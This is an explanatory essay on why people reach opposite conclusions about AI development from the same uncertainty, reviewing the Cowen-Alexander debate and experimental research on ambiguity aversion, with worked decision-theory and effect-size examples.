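# Why people draw opposite conclusions from the same uncertainty about AI: the psychological explanations and their evidence

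## One admission of ignorance, two opposite conclusions

Nobody can say with much confidence what artificial intelligence will do once it matches or surpasses people at most kinds of work. Many of those who argue about its development freely admit this, yet some conclude that development should go ahead and others that it should slow down or wait. Both groups draw a directional conclusion, meaning one that favours a particular course, from uncertainty alone.

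Psychologists have described several habits of judgment that might explain the split. People tend to prefer known odds to unknown ones (ambiguity aversion), to judge harm from acting more harshly than equal harm from not acting (omission bias), and to favour the present course simply because it is already in place (status quo bias). They also judge risks by an overall good or bad feeling (the affect heuristic) and by how easily examples come to mind (availability), and they handle evidence in ways that lead to the conclusion they want (motivated reasoning). A rival view is that the two sides hold different beliefs about the world and each reasons sensibly enough from them, without bias. People who think a catastrophe from advanced AI is likely enough to demand caution are called "risk-concerned" here, and those who do not are called "risk-skeptical", without implying that either group is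 in error.

### The exchange of March 2023

Two bloggers had this argument in an unusually pure form in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. Tyler Cowen, an economist at George Mason University, argued for going ahead with AI in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution. The post was about existential risk, the danger that AI wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects.

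Cowen begins by arguing that when the printing press was new, no one had any real idea of the changes it would bring, and that the same was true of fossil fuels and fire. The press enabled the scientific revolution, but it also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He thinks anyone redoing world history would still choose to have it. In his view, people can forecast the short-term effects of a radical technology, though imperfectly, but no one is good at forecasting its medium- or long-term effects.

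From this he draws "radical agnosticism", the view that every specific scenario is pretty unlikely. Extinction by AI is then a distant possibility, and the fact that it is on a par with all the others should not impress anyone. His theory of why worried people get more worried is that destruction is easier to describe than creation, so people who reason about the future from a blank slate grow gloomier the longer they reason.

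He then considers an objection: would you board a plane if you were radically uncertain whether it could land? He answers that no one can stay on the ground. Americans have lived through a period of relative safety and slow technological change, he argues, but it is ending anyway, so there is no "ongoing stasis" to preserve. The question is then whether people will gain anything from the disruption, and he thinks AI will bring them cheap and plentiful intelligence, help against other existential risks, and a longer run of American predominance. He argues that waiting would bring a "more Chinese" version of the alignment problem (the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), and he sees no prospect of international cooperation when governments cannot even revive the World Trade Organization. He concludes that "we should take the plunge", though he still favours work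 on alignment and has funded some of it.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, answered with *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain and nobody can predict anything about it. Alexander thought people had made the same mistake about when powerful AI would arrive. They assumed it was far off because they had no idea of the date, but an unknown date sometimes turns out to be soon.

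He says he cannot find a strong version of Cowen's argument, and tries three reconstructions. He tests the first two against an imaginary case in which astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth.

On the first reconstruction, things hardly ever kill off humanity, so the estimate should stay very low without strong arguments to the contrary. But no one has a base rate for alien starships or for building something cleverer than people. If the comparison class is major inventions since agriculture, about a hundred have appeared and none has killed everyone, which gives a rate near 0%. Counting instead the dozen or so occasions when an early human species gave rise to a more intelligent successor and then vanished gives a rate near 100%. The second count is biologically doubtful (australopithecines did not build *Homo habilis*), but Alexander needs to show only that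 the choice of comparison class determines the answer and that Cowen has not argued for his.

The second reconstruction is based on counting outcomes. On this argument, if there are a hundred possible outcomes and death is one of them, the chance of death is 1%. The aliens might want to study us, buy uranium from us, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus, and "they kill everyone" is just one possibility among many. This treats the scenarios as equally specific and equally likely, which they are not, and anyone could halve the estimated danger by doubling the length of the list. This seems to me the most damaging of Alexander's replies, because it bears directly on Cowen's phrase about every specific scenario being unlikely. Extinction is an outcome that many different scenarios could share, so it can be probable even if each of those scenarios is improbable.

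On the third, a claim without proof gets a probability of zero. Alexander compares this to doctors announcing early in the coronavirus pandemic that there was "no evidence" of spread between humans, before anyone had done the studies.

His own estimate at the time was a 33% chance that AI would cause human extinction, and he cited a survey by the researcher Katja Grace in which the median AI researcher's estimate was 5–10%. He wanted Cowen to give a number too, and complained that "distant possibility" lets a writer sound modest without giving one. He added that a person who is totally uncertain about a statement, such as the nonsense example "are bloxors greeblic?", should give it a 50% probability. In his view, anyone who gives a different figure is relying on something besides uncertainty and has to justify it.

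### What each man adds to the ignorance

Alexander refutes the inference from "nobody knows" to "probably safe", but not Cowen's whole case, because he doesn't address the claims about stasis, China and benefits in the middle of Cowen's post. Those claims are contestable forecasts of what happens if America waits, not professions of ignorance. A reader could accept Alexander's 33% estimate and still agree with Cowen about going ahead with AI if they thought the alternative was worse.

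Cowen applies his agnosticism much more strictly to the scenarios he doubts than to the ones he relies on. If no one can foresee the medium-term effects of a radical technology, it is hard to see how anyone can know that the benefits will considerably outweigh the harms, or that a Chinese lead would turn out worse.

The 50% rule suits a yes-or-no question about which one knows nothing, but the result depends on how someone frames the question. For example, total ignorance about whether AI will cause extinction gives 50%, while spreading that ignorance evenly across extinction, stagnation and flourishing gives extinction a third. This is a milder form of the counting problem Alexander found in Cowen. Alexander does not apply the rule to AI himself. His 33% comes from having thought about the question a lot, and by his own standard it needs a specific case to support it just as much as Cowen's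 "distant" does.

### From ignorance to caution

The aeroplane question, which Cowen quotes in order to reject, illustrates the opposite inference. Most people would refuse to board, but they would be relying on knowledge that the ground is safe, a crash is fatal, and another flight will leave tomorrow. If the departure lounge were on fire, uncertainty about the landing would no longer be a reason to stay. Cowen and his imagined objector disagree about whether staying put is safe.

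People also make the cautious inference in earnest. In September 2026, after several leaders of AI companies had called for slower progress, The Irish Times column *‘I told you so’ will be too late when it comes to AI* (2026) backed them. It argues that slowing down is rational when risks are "unknown, perhaps huge, and also hard to contain". Only the first description is an admission of ignorance. The argument depends on the other two, because an unknown risk that was small or easily reversed would give no reason to slow down.

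Michael Nielsen, a physicist and writer at the Astera Institute, gets closer to a pure version in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024). Skeptics ask for a detailed, plausible account of how a superintelligence could cause a catastrophe. Nielsen answers that we should not expect to foresee what such a system could do, since it would see possibilities that we do not, and that any route to disaster people can already describe in detail does not take superhuman intelligence to find. Unforeseeability leads Cowen to discount each scenario, but it leads Nielsen to expect that he would have no scenario to offer even if the danger were real. This is a fair reply to the demand for details, but it is not by itself evidence of danger, since a harmless superintelligence would be just as hard to anticipate. For that, Nielsen openly relies on a further belief, that science will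 probably one day discover "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple procedures with which a small group could do catastrophic damage, and that superintelligence would hasten their discovery.

### Where the two men stood in 2026

Neither has changed sides. In March 2026, The Free Press published Cowen's *How to Lose the AI Arms Race*, with a summary line warning that America's enemies will not slow down even if its government is tempted to. When a friend asked him that summer what could stop or significantly slow AI, he answered "Not much," as he recounted in The Free Press. He still starts from the premise that keeping things as they are is not an option.

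His agnosticism now looks more selective. In May 2026 he told a conference in New York that AI "will not bring mass unemployment" but will change most jobs (Fortune, 2026). That is a confident prediction about a radical technology, though it doesn't flatly contradict his earlier position, which always allowed for short-term forecasts. By September he was also challenging people who worry about AI to make predictions that an investor could act on. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, replied that such people had mostly given him bullish investment advice, and that "buy Nvidia" had paid off well.

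Alexander still gives probabilities despite his uncertainty. In *My AI Opinions* (June 2026), he put the chance of AI able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs at 25% by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He kept part of the remaining probability for the possibility that he is "fundamentally wrong about everything". His uncertainty widens his range of dates but doesn't make his forecast more reassuring. In October, he made an argument similar to his 2023 reply in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, saying that progress will level off eventually but no one has a compelling reason to place the ceiling just short of human ability.

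Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, reports that Alexander still supports advocacy for a global pause but opposes a campaign for worried employees of AI companies to stop unilaterally and raise the alarm. Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, writes in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) that Alexander's fallback, if no pause comes, is for the more careful companies to build powerful AI as fast as they can, use their lead to make it safer, and release it only when less careful rivals are about to catch up. Buterin dislikes the plan, though he claims only medium confidence in his own views and thinks anyone with more is "totally crazy". The fallback has much in common with Cowen's argument about China. A writer worried about AI risk who comes to believe that rivals will not stop can end up recommending speed without changing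 his view of how dangerous the technology is.

### Why ignorance favours neither course

A little algebra shows where the direction comes from. Let *p* be the chance that going ahead ends in catastrophe, *L* the loss if it does, *B* the benefit if it does not, and *W* the value of waiting. Someone who weighs outcomes by their probability should go ahead when

(1 − *p*) × *B* − *p* × *L* > *W*.

Saying "nobody knows" doesn't give a value to any of the four letters. Suppose two people agree that *p* is one third, *B* is 1 and *L* is 10. Going ahead then scores about −2.7. If waiting leaves things as they are, *W* is 0 and both should wait. But if one of them thinks waiting hands the technology to a reckless rival, and scores that at −5, that person should go ahead. The two share every belief about the danger of the technology but disagree about *W*.

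People who refuse to fill in the letters still need a default, a course to follow unless someone shows good reason to depart from it. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, state theirs in AI as Normal Technology's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, a 2024 essay that they reposted in 2026. They argue that estimates of extinction risk rest on no validated method, and that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom on the strength of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Their conclusion depends on the second claim, because someone who held instead that a company must demonstrate safety before it exposes the public to a new danger could take the same unreliability as grounds for a ban.

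So something besides ignorance must determine which conclusion a person draws. It may be an ordinary belief about rivals or benefits, or a principle about who has the burden of proof. It may also be a quirk of judgment that the person would reject if they noticed it, and the psychological explanations concern these quirks.

### Three tests for a psychological explanation

Each proposed bias has to pass three tests. The first is whether the effect replicates, meaning that other researchers find it when they look for it again. A bias found in only one laboratory is not a sound explanation for what people conclude about AI or anything else.

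The hardest test for a psychological explanation is whether it can account for both conclusions. A bias toward caution that nearly everyone shares might explain why the public is cautious, but not why some people say "go ahead." To produce a split, the bias has to be stronger in some people than in others, or favor different options for different people. For instance, a preference for the present course could favor different options if people disagree about what the present course is.

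Has anyone observed it in judgments about AI? Findings from experiments on gambles, vaccines or pension plans may not carry over to superintelligence.

### Reading the experiments

Applying these tests takes a small stock of technical terms. Decision theorists speak of risk when the probabilities are known and of ambiguity when they are not. Betting on a fair coin involves risk. Betting on a tennis match between two players you have never heard of involves ambiguity. With credible people putting the chance of extinction from AI anywhere from a few per cent to a third and beyond, AI belongs with the tennis match. (Daniel Ellsberg's urns, the classic demonstration that people treat the two differently, belong to the discussion of ambiguity aversion.)

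An effect size measures how big a difference is, not whether it exists. In a hypothetical study, 100 people read that experts disagree about the dangers of AI, and another 100 read that experts agree. All of them then rate their support for a pause from 0 to 100. The first group averages 60 and the second 50, with a standard deviation (the typical spread of answers around the average) of 20 in each. Cohen's *d* is the difference divided by that spread, which here is 10/20, or 0.5. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Even with a medium effect, the groups overlap a lot. A randomly chosen person from the first group would give a higher rating than one from the second only about 64% of the time.

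Hedges' *g* is *d* with a correction for small samples, where *d* slightly overestimates the effect. With 10 people in each group, a *d* of 0.5 becomes a *g* of 0.48, and with 100 in each, the two are almost the same.

The correlation *r* measures how closely two quantities move together, on a scale from −1 to 1. If support for a pause correlates with age at *r* = 0.3, then age accounts for 9% of the variation in support (0.3 squared). For two groups of equal size, a *d* of 0.5 corresponds to an *r* of about 0.24, so values of *d* and *r* can't be compared directly.

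Cramér's *V* is a similar measure for answers that fall into categories. It ranges from 0, meaning no association, to 1, meaning a perfect one. If 60 of the 100 people in one group and 40 of the 100 in the other vote for a pause, *V* is 0.2.

Any such figure comes from a sample, and another sample would give a different figure. Researchers express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. In the imagined experiment, the interval around *d* = 0.5 runs from about 0.22 to 0.78, so the true effect could easily be small or nearly large. With 1,000 people in each group, the interval would narrow to between 0.41 and 0.59.

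A direct replication repeats a study as closely as possible with new participants, using the same two texts and the same scale, perhaps in another country. If the difference appears again, chance is a poor explanation for the first result.

Preregistration means publicly fixing the hypotheses and analysis before collecting the data. Without it, a researcher could ask ten questions about AI and report only the one that gave the hoped-for result. If the ten questions are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is about 40%.

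Publication bias arises when positive results are more likely to be published than null ones. If twenty teams test for an effect that does not exist, on average one of them will find it by chance at the usual 5% threshold. If only that study is published, readers see only evidence that the effect is real. A meta-analysis, which pools the results of many studies into one estimate, will be biased in the same way unless researchers find the unpublished studies or correct for their absence. This is one reason a large preregistered replication often finds a smaller effect than the published studies before it, and why it deserves more weight than they do.

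## Ambiguity aversion: preferring known odds

A preference for known odds counts as ambiguity aversion only when nothing suggests that the unknown odds are worse. Of the psychological explanations, this one is the closest to the argument about AI, because both sides agree that the odds are unknown. It most obviously explains why some people urge caution, but it could also explain why others want to go ahead, if they see going ahead as the option with known odds.

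### Ellsberg's two urns

The economist Daniel Ellsberg described the classic demonstration of ambiguity aversion in 1961. Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty*, retell its simplest version. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. You win a prize for drawing a ball of a given colour. Most people want to draw from the 50–50 urn when that colour is red, and also when it is black.

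Either choice makes sense on its own, but no single probability of drawing red from the unknown urn is consistent with both. If you avoid the unknown urn when betting on red because you suspect it is mostly black, you should prefer it when betting on black. Let *q* be your probability of drawing red from the unknown urn. Preferring the 50–50 urn for red means that *q* is less than ½, but preferring it for black means that 1 − *q* is less than ½, so *q* is more than ½. Rode (1999) makes the same point by adding the probabilities that the two choices imply for red and black, which sum to less than 1 although every ball is one or the other.

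In 1961 the decision theorist Howard Raiffa pointed out that you can also remove the ambiguity easily by tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on. Your chance of winning from the unknown urn is then ½ × *q* + ½ × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the proportion of balls of one colour. This equals ½ whatever the urn contains.

People aren't easily talked out of the preference, though. Chen (2024), in *Is ambiguity aversion a preference?*, cites a 1974 study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which 80% of participants still showed the aversion after hearing about the paradox. If a bias is something people would reject once they noticed it, the aversion was not a bias for most of these participants.

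### Ranking options by their worst case

Economists have tried to describe what such people are doing, and the best-known attempt is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. A maxmin chooser does not settle on one probability. She keeps a whole set of probabilities that she regards as admissible, works out how good each option would be under every one of them, and scores the option by the lowest result:

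value of an option = the minimum, over all admissible probabilities, of its expected utility.

She then picks the option with the highest score. Suppose the prize is $100 and her utility equals the dollars she wins. A bet on the 50–50 urn is worth $50. If she considers every mix possible in the other urn, the worst case for a bet on red is that all the balls are black, and the worst case for a bet on black is that they are all red. Either bet is worth nothing in its worst case, so she chooses the 50–50 urn both times. The rule avoids the contradiction by using a different worst case for each bet.

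Suppose someone thinks that building advanced AI soon carries between a 1% and 20% chance of catastrophe, and that pausing carries a known 5% chance, perhaps from other disasters that AI would have helped to prevent. If a catastrophe is scored as 0 and any other outcome as 1, building is worth 0.80 at worst and pausing 0.95, so a maxmin chooser pauses. Now suppose she begins to worry that a pause would drive the work into secret military projects, and revises the chance of catastrophe from pausing to between 1% and 30%. Pausing is then worth 0.70 at worst, so she chooses to build, even though her estimate of the risk from building hasn't changed.

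This example doesn't quite isolate ambiguity aversion, because someone who doesn't mind ambiguity and compares the midpoints of the ranges would make the same choices (10.5% against 5% in the first case, and 10.5% against 15.5% in the second). Ambiguity aversion changes the choice only when the better-understood option is worse on average, as in the last two rows below.

| Chance of catastrophe if we build | Chance of catastrophe if we pause | Choice by the middle of the range | Choice by the worst case |
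|---|---|---|---|
| 1–20% | 5% | Pause | Pause |
| 1–20% | 1–30% | Build | Build |
| 1–20% | 12% | Build | Pause |
| 16% | 1–30% | Pause | Build |

Ambiguity aversion favours whichever option has the narrower range, unless that option's worst case is bad enough. It doesn't inherently favour old technology or standing still. It turns a builder into a pauser when pausing has a known 12%, and does the reverse when building has a known 16%. A reader who disliked ambiguity and accepted Cowen's claim that there is no stasis left to preserve would no longer see pausing as the known option, and so would lose this reason to pause.

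Two people with the same ranges could also disagree. A looser version of the rule, called α-maxmin, averages the worst and best cases, with weight α on the worst. In the table's first row, someone using this rule treats the chance of catastrophe from building as α × 20% + (1 − α) × 1% and compares it with 5%. They build if their α is below about 0.21 and pause if it is above.

Under either version, the choice depends heavily on who sets the ends of the range. If a maxmin chooser includes one forecaster's estimate of 40% in her set, that estimate determines her choice, however many other forecasters say 2%. Credible estimates about AI differ widely, so this is a serious drawback to using the rule as advice, though people may still reason this way.

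### Betting on what one feels one knows

People also prefer some ambiguous bets to bets with known odds. In experiments from 1991 that Fox and colleagues describe, Chip Heath and Amos Tversky asked students to predict football games and the results of the 1988 presidential election in various states. When students who followed football but not politics gave a team a 70% chance of winning, they preferred betting on that team to drawing from an urn in which 70 of the 100 chips were winners. But they preferred an urn with matching odds to betting on their election predictions. Students who followed politics but not football did the reverse.

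These students all seem to have disliked betting on subjects they knew little about, and they made opposite choices because those subjects differed. This is the closest the gambling experiments come to the split over AI. Two people who agree that nobody knows what will happen with AI might still differ over whether to pause it. An engineer who works with AI models every day but has no idea how governments would enforce a pause might prefer to risk continuing development, while a diplomat who has negotiated arms treaties but finds the models baffling might prefer to risk relying on a treaty.

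Fox and colleagues add that people's preferences depend on whether uncertainty is about something a person could in principle find out (epistemic) or is due to chance (aleatory). For example, an urn might hold three balls, each red or black, in an unknown mix. A person can bet that one ball drawn at random will be red, or that most of the balls are red. If there is no reason to expect one colour more than the other, both bets have even odds. In their preregistered experiments, participants who disliked ambiguity preferred bets that involved more chance, such as the single draw, which can win even if most of the balls are black. Describing the same uncertainty as more like chance or more like missing knowledge also changed how attractive people found it.

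If ambiguity aversion carries over to AI, a "10% chance of doom" might put people off less than the question of whether anyone understands what goes on inside these systems, because the percentage sounds like known odds.

### Why people avoid unknown odds

People may prefer known odds for several reasons, which have different consequences for an argument about AI. In *Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance*, Curley, Yates and Abrams (1986) tested six explanations in five experiments with money lotteries. Only one, which they called "other-evaluation", affected what people chose. On this explanation, people expect others to judge their decision, so they pick the option that is easiest to justify, which is usually the one with the clearest odds.

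A 2008 experiment by Stefan Trautmann and others, described by Fox and colleagues, supports this. The prize was one of two DVDs, and participants could keep their favourite secret. When observers did not know which DVD a participant wanted, they could not tell whether the participant had won or lost, and ambiguity aversion shrank or vanished.

The wish to avoid blame could push people toward opposite decisions about AI, depending on whom they must answer to. A company director may have to justify a pause to investors, while a safety official will have to explain why she allowed a system that then did harm.

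Sze Ying Yiu and Gilad Feldman set out to repeat the 1986 work with a larger sample. According to PCI Registered Reports' *Reducing ambiguity in the psychological understanding of ambiguity avoidance* (2022), reviewers approved their plan before any data existed, which is a strong form of preregistration. The results appear in Yiu's master's thesis at the University of Hong Kong, *Curley, Yates & Abram, 1986* (2022). After exclusions, the sample was 804 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

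Ambiguity avoidance appeared again, with a Cramér's *V* of 0.18, slightly weaker than the 0.2 for the imagined 60–40 vote on a pause. The confidence interval runs from 0.05 to 0.27, so the true effect could be tiny. People who disliked risk also tended to dislike ambiguity (*r* = 0.38, in a group of about 200), but dislike of risk accounts for only about 14% of the variation in ambiguity avoidance.

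The new study disagreed with the 1986 study about why people avoid unknown odds. It supported three explanations, which were fear of other people's judgment (*d* = 1.41), expected regret (*d* = 1.43) and hostility bias, the expectation that unknown odds are stacked against you. Only fear of judgment had made a difference in 1986. All three new effects are very large. The hostility effect is 2.66 on Cohen's *h*, which compares two proportions and has a maximum of about 3.14. An *h* of 2.66 is roughly the gap between 1.5% and 98.5%.

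Because the effect was so close to the maximum, it matters how the researchers produced it. Under the approved plan, participants in the hostility condition read that the mix in the unknown bag was likely to be biased against them. One reviewer, Hayley Jach, objected that this gives people information about the odds. The researchers replied, in PCI Registered Reports' *Reply to decision letter #175*, that the sentence gives no information about the actual odds. They kept it and added questions about how ambiguous each bag seemed.

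Jach's objection seems right. Anyone who believes that a bag is probably rigged has an ordinary reason to avoid it, so avoiding it is not ambiguity aversion by the usual definition. The experiment can show that people avoid a bag after reading that it is biased, but it gives much weaker evidence that they suspect a bias when no one has mentioned one. In the 1986 version, participants were instead asked to think about how they would fill the bag themselves, and whether they could rig it against a player who might choose either colour. They could not, since every ball that hurts a bet on red helps a bet on black. That study found no support for hostility bias.

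Hostility bias still matters here because it is the only one of these mechanisms that changes what people believe. In the third row of the table, building carries a chance of catastrophe between 1% and 20%, and pausing carries a known 12% chance. Someone who fears blame or regret may think 10.5% is a fair estimate for building and still pause, because they would feel worse about a disaster caused by building. Someone with a hostility bias thinks the true chance is near the top of the range, say 18%, so they pause because they believe it is safer.

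A survey could distinguish these explanations by asking people how likely they think harm is. Concern about blame or regret wouldn't change their estimate, but hostility bias, the expectation that the unknown will go against them, would raise it. However, the survey couldn't distinguish hostility bias from a well-founded belief that the danger is high. That expectation is sometimes reasonable with AI because, unlike an urn, an AI company has commercial reasons to play down its product's risks, and a rival government has reasons to cheat on a pause.

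### When nobody else knows either

Chen thinks this kind of good judgment explains much of the original effect. In the standard experiment, the participant does not know what is in the urn, but whoever filled it might. People have learned to be wary of deals in which the other party knows more, as when buying a used car, and they may be applying that sensible habit to a situation that only resembles such a deal.

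To test this, Chen had participants in Zurich create the uncertainty themselves. Across 16 sessions, 418 people each picked one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley face. They could then bet on a fair coin or on which symbol most of the others in the room had picked. No one, including the experimenter, knew the answer in advance. In 14 of the 16 sessions, more people bet on the symbols than on the coin. In a further experiment, participants could bet on a ball drawn from a virtual urn filled with the other participants' symbols, and a winning bet paid €4. Most people again preferred the ambiguous bet.

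This reverses Ellsberg's result, but participants may have believed that they were good at guessing what other people would pick. They tended to bet on the symbol they had picked themselves. In one of the paid sessions, 60% of the 30 participants chose the same arrow, so a good guesser had better than even odds. Chen accepts that the hope of better odds may have outweighed a slight aversion to ambiguity in some people.

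Other attempts to remove the informed party have had conflicting results. Chen reports that Chen Li, Uyanga Turmunkh and Peter Wakker found no aversion in 2020 when fellow participants filled the urn. But in 2015, Jörg Oechssler and Alex Roomets filled a bag by letting balls bounce down a slope studded with nails, which volunteers had hammered in without knowing the purpose. Most of their participants were still averse, at about the usual rate. Chen suspects that those participants avoided the bag because the instructions said the aim was to make it unpredictable.

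In a 2002 experiment described by Fox and colleagues, Clare Chow and Rakesh Sarin offered people a bet on which of two apples had more seeds. People would pay more for the bet while the apples were still whole than after someone else had cut them open and counted. If people think nobody knows the odds on AI, as with the whole apples, the ambiguity should bother them less than Ellsberg's urn does. If they suspect that AI companies already know the odds, it should bother them more. So two people could agree that the public doesn't know the odds and still react differently because only one of them thinks the companies do.

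Ambiguity aversion also depends on having something to compare with. Fox and Tversky (1995), in *Ambiguity aversion and comparative ignorance*, found that it appeared when the same person judged a bet with known odds alongside one with unknown odds, and seemed to disappear when each person saw only one of the bets. Someone who reads an article about the dangers of AI and never weighs them against the dangers of a pause is like the participants who saw only one bet. The effect should be stronger among people who have followed the debate and directly compare developing AI with pausing it.

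### Avoiding ambiguity that can only help

Jabarian and Lazarus (2022), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, report what may be the most striking version of the effect. They used the same two urns but changed the bet. You draw a ball, put it back, draw again from the same urn, and win if the colours match. If a fraction *q* of the balls are red, the chance of a match is

*q*² + (1 − *q*)².

For the 50–50 urn, this chance is exactly ½. Any other mix gives a higher chance, such as 5/9 when one third of the balls are red. So the unknown urn never offers worse odds than the known one in this bet, and it probably offers better odds.

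The researchers asked Americans how much money they would accept in place of each bet, with a prize of $3. The final sample was 708 people, after the researchers removed 172 who failed attention or consistency checks. On average, participants valued the one-ball bet on the 50–50 urn at $1.18 and the two-ball bet on the unknown urn at $1.01. About 55% valued the 50–50 bet more. This percentage comes from stated values, not direct choices between the bets, and it includes people whose two values differed by only a few cents. But the average gap of 17 cents is too large to be due to chance.

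This is hard to explain with maxmin. The worst case for the unknown urn is an even mix, which gives the same ½ chance as the known urn, so a maxmin chooser should be indifferent between them. If people will still pay to avoid the unknown urn, fear of a bad outcome can't be the whole reason, and they may dislike ambiguity itself.

Participants might also have misunderstood the bet. To check, Jabarian and Lazarus gave 179 of them partial information about the urn's contents. These people valued the two-ball bet at about $0.99 when the urn held between 40 and 60 red balls, and at $2.08 when it held at least 95, so they evidently understood that a lopsided urn was better. They still showed the same preference for the 50–50 bet as everyone else. However, people may have imagined that the mix could change between the two draws, as if there were two separate urns. A group of 192 participants valued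 a bet with two separate unknown urns almost the same as the original bet, which is consistent with that mistake, and Jabarian and Lazarus say they cannot rule it out.

Complexity may also account for some of the effect. Another 158 participants valued a one-ball bet on an urn whose contents a fair lottery would decide, with every mix equally likely. The odds of winning are a known 50%, yet people valued this bet about 7 cents lower than one on the simple 50–50 urn. They valued the ordinary Ellsberg bet about 12 cents lower. For the most part, the same people disliked both bets. So some of what looks like a dislike of unknown odds is probably a dislike of odds that take effort to work out. More evidence about AI risk reduces ambiguity, but a longer and more intricate report might leave readers just as uneasy as before.

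Aversion also depends on the amount of ambiguity, and many people seem to like a little of it. When 98 students at a European business school bet on urns after seeing samples of up to twelve balls, their aversion generally grew as the sample got smaller. Forty of them liked the unknown urn when the sample revealed nearly everything about it and disliked it when the sample revealed little. Two people with this same preference could disagree about AI if they differ on how much the past few years of models reveal about the next ones. The one who thinks they reveal a lot would be comfortable going ahead, while the one who thinks they reveal almost nothing would want to wait.

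### Small chances and large losses

Ellsberg's bets offer a moderate chance of winning something, while the argument about AI is largely about a smaller chance of losing everything. People's attitudes to ambiguity change with the kind of bet. Curley and Yates (1989), in *An empirical evaluation of descriptive models of ambiguity reactions in choice situations*, asked people to rank lotteries that paid a sum of money or nothing. When the chance of winning was around 50% or 75%, people gave up some expected winnings to avoid ambiguity. When it was around 25%, many gave up expected winnings to get ambiguity. Presumably, when the stated odds are poor, people hope the unclear odds are better.

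The pattern is also more complicated for losses. In *Ambiguity aversion is the exception*, Kocher, Lahno and Trautmann (2015) gave 501 people €20 each and had them choose between a bag with known odds and one with unknown odds. Each person saw only one type of bet. The table shows the share who chose the bag with unknown odds in four of the seven types, first for everyone and then without people whose later answers showed they were nearly indifferent.

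| Type of bet | Chose the unknown bag, everyone | Chose the unknown bag, without the near-indifferent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance of winning €20 | 38.9% | 15.4% |
| 50% chance of losing €20 | 47.9% | 64.7% |
| 10% chance of winning €20 | 57.7% | 71.4% |
| 10% chance of losing €20 | 63.0% | 28.0% |

When all participants are counted, Ellsberg's effect appears only in the top row. It appears there even though the experimenters did not know the mix either, which counts somewhat against Chen's explanation. Between 63% and 78% of participants in these four groups were close to indifferent. Unlike Yiu, Kocher and colleagues found no significant correlation between attitudes to risk and attitudes to ambiguity.

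The bottom row matters most for AI. A clear majority of the full sample preferred the unknown chance of a loss, but most of the 25 people who weren't close to indifferent avoided it, consistent with earlier studies. Together, the two figures imply that about four in five of the near-indifferent people chose the unknown bag, so the majority in the full sample was due to people who had little preference either way.

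Another bet, with a 90% chance of winning €10 and a 10% chance of losing €10, is closer to how people usually picture AI. When people chose directly between the bags, 58% took the unknown one, which is not distinguishable from an even split. But when Kocher and colleagues worked out what known chance of losing the same people would accept in its place, the typical answer was 12%, a significant sign of aversion.

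A person's attitude to ambiguity matters more as the stakes rise. Suppose a catastrophe would mean losing 1,000 units, and compare a known chance of 2% with an unknown one between 0% and 4%. Someone who takes the middle of the range expects to lose 20 units either way. A maxmin chooser assumes the chance is 4%, so they count the unknown chance as a loss of 40 units and would give up as much as 20 units of benefit to swap it for the known one. Someone who likes ambiguity would give up something to keep the unknown chance. The experiments don't show which of these people is typical when the chance is small and the loss is large. The largest loss in Kocher and colleagues' study was €20, which the experimenters had just given to the participants.

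The people with definite attitudes avoided ambiguity about a small chance of a loss and tended to welcome it when the chance was around a half. If this pattern holds for AI, someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% would tend to avoid ambiguity, while someone who puts it at 50% would tend to welcome it. Where building AI is the ambiguous course, this would make the risk-skeptical person warier and the risk-concerned person bolder, narrowing their disagreement. The idea is worth testing, but it deserves little confidence because the groups behind the pattern had only about 16 to 26 people in them.

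People with definite attitudes liked ambiguity about a small chance of a gain and disliked it about a small chance of a loss. This pattern could also divide people over AI. Those who think of advanced AI as a small chance of curing most diseases would find its uncertainty attractive, while those who think of it as a small chance of extinction would find the same uncertainty repellent.

### How ambiguity aversion does on the three tests

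The basic effect replicates. Rode describes two decades of research in which it persisted despite vigorous attempts to eliminate it, and Yiu found it again in a modest preregistered study. But it replicates best in the kind of bet that Ellsberg invented, where the gain is moderately likely and the two options are presented side by side. The explanations for the effect have held up less well. Researchers disagree about the roles of hostility and regret, and an explanation based on luck has also run into trouble. Pulford and Gill (2014), in *Good luck, bad luck, and ambiguity aversion*, first found that making people feel lucky with a rigged wheel of fortune turned their usual aversion into a liking for ambiguity, but the result then failed to replicate in five larger experiments.

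Ambiguity aversion can lead to both conclusions, as the build-or-pause table shows, provided that the two sides disagree about which course has the clearer odds. Whether people expect a pause to be safe and predictable depends on what they believe about rivals, governments and the technology itself. Once two people differ on that, their beliefs may be enough to explain their choices without any ambiguity aversion, as in the first two rows of the table. Ambiguity aversion helps explain their choices only when the options are fairly evenly matched, or when people who hold the same beliefs differ in how much ambiguity they will tolerate. The second possibility also requires each person's tolerance to be reasonably stable from one situation to another.

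None of these experiments tested judgments about AI. White and Perfors point out in *Ambiguity aversion in qualitative contexts* that most studies use contrived bets for money, and that no one knows much about how far the aversion extends beyond them. A familiar exception is the experiment in which parents hesitate over a vaccine because they cannot tell which children it might harm, but it does not separate ambiguity aversion from a reluctance to cause harm by acting.

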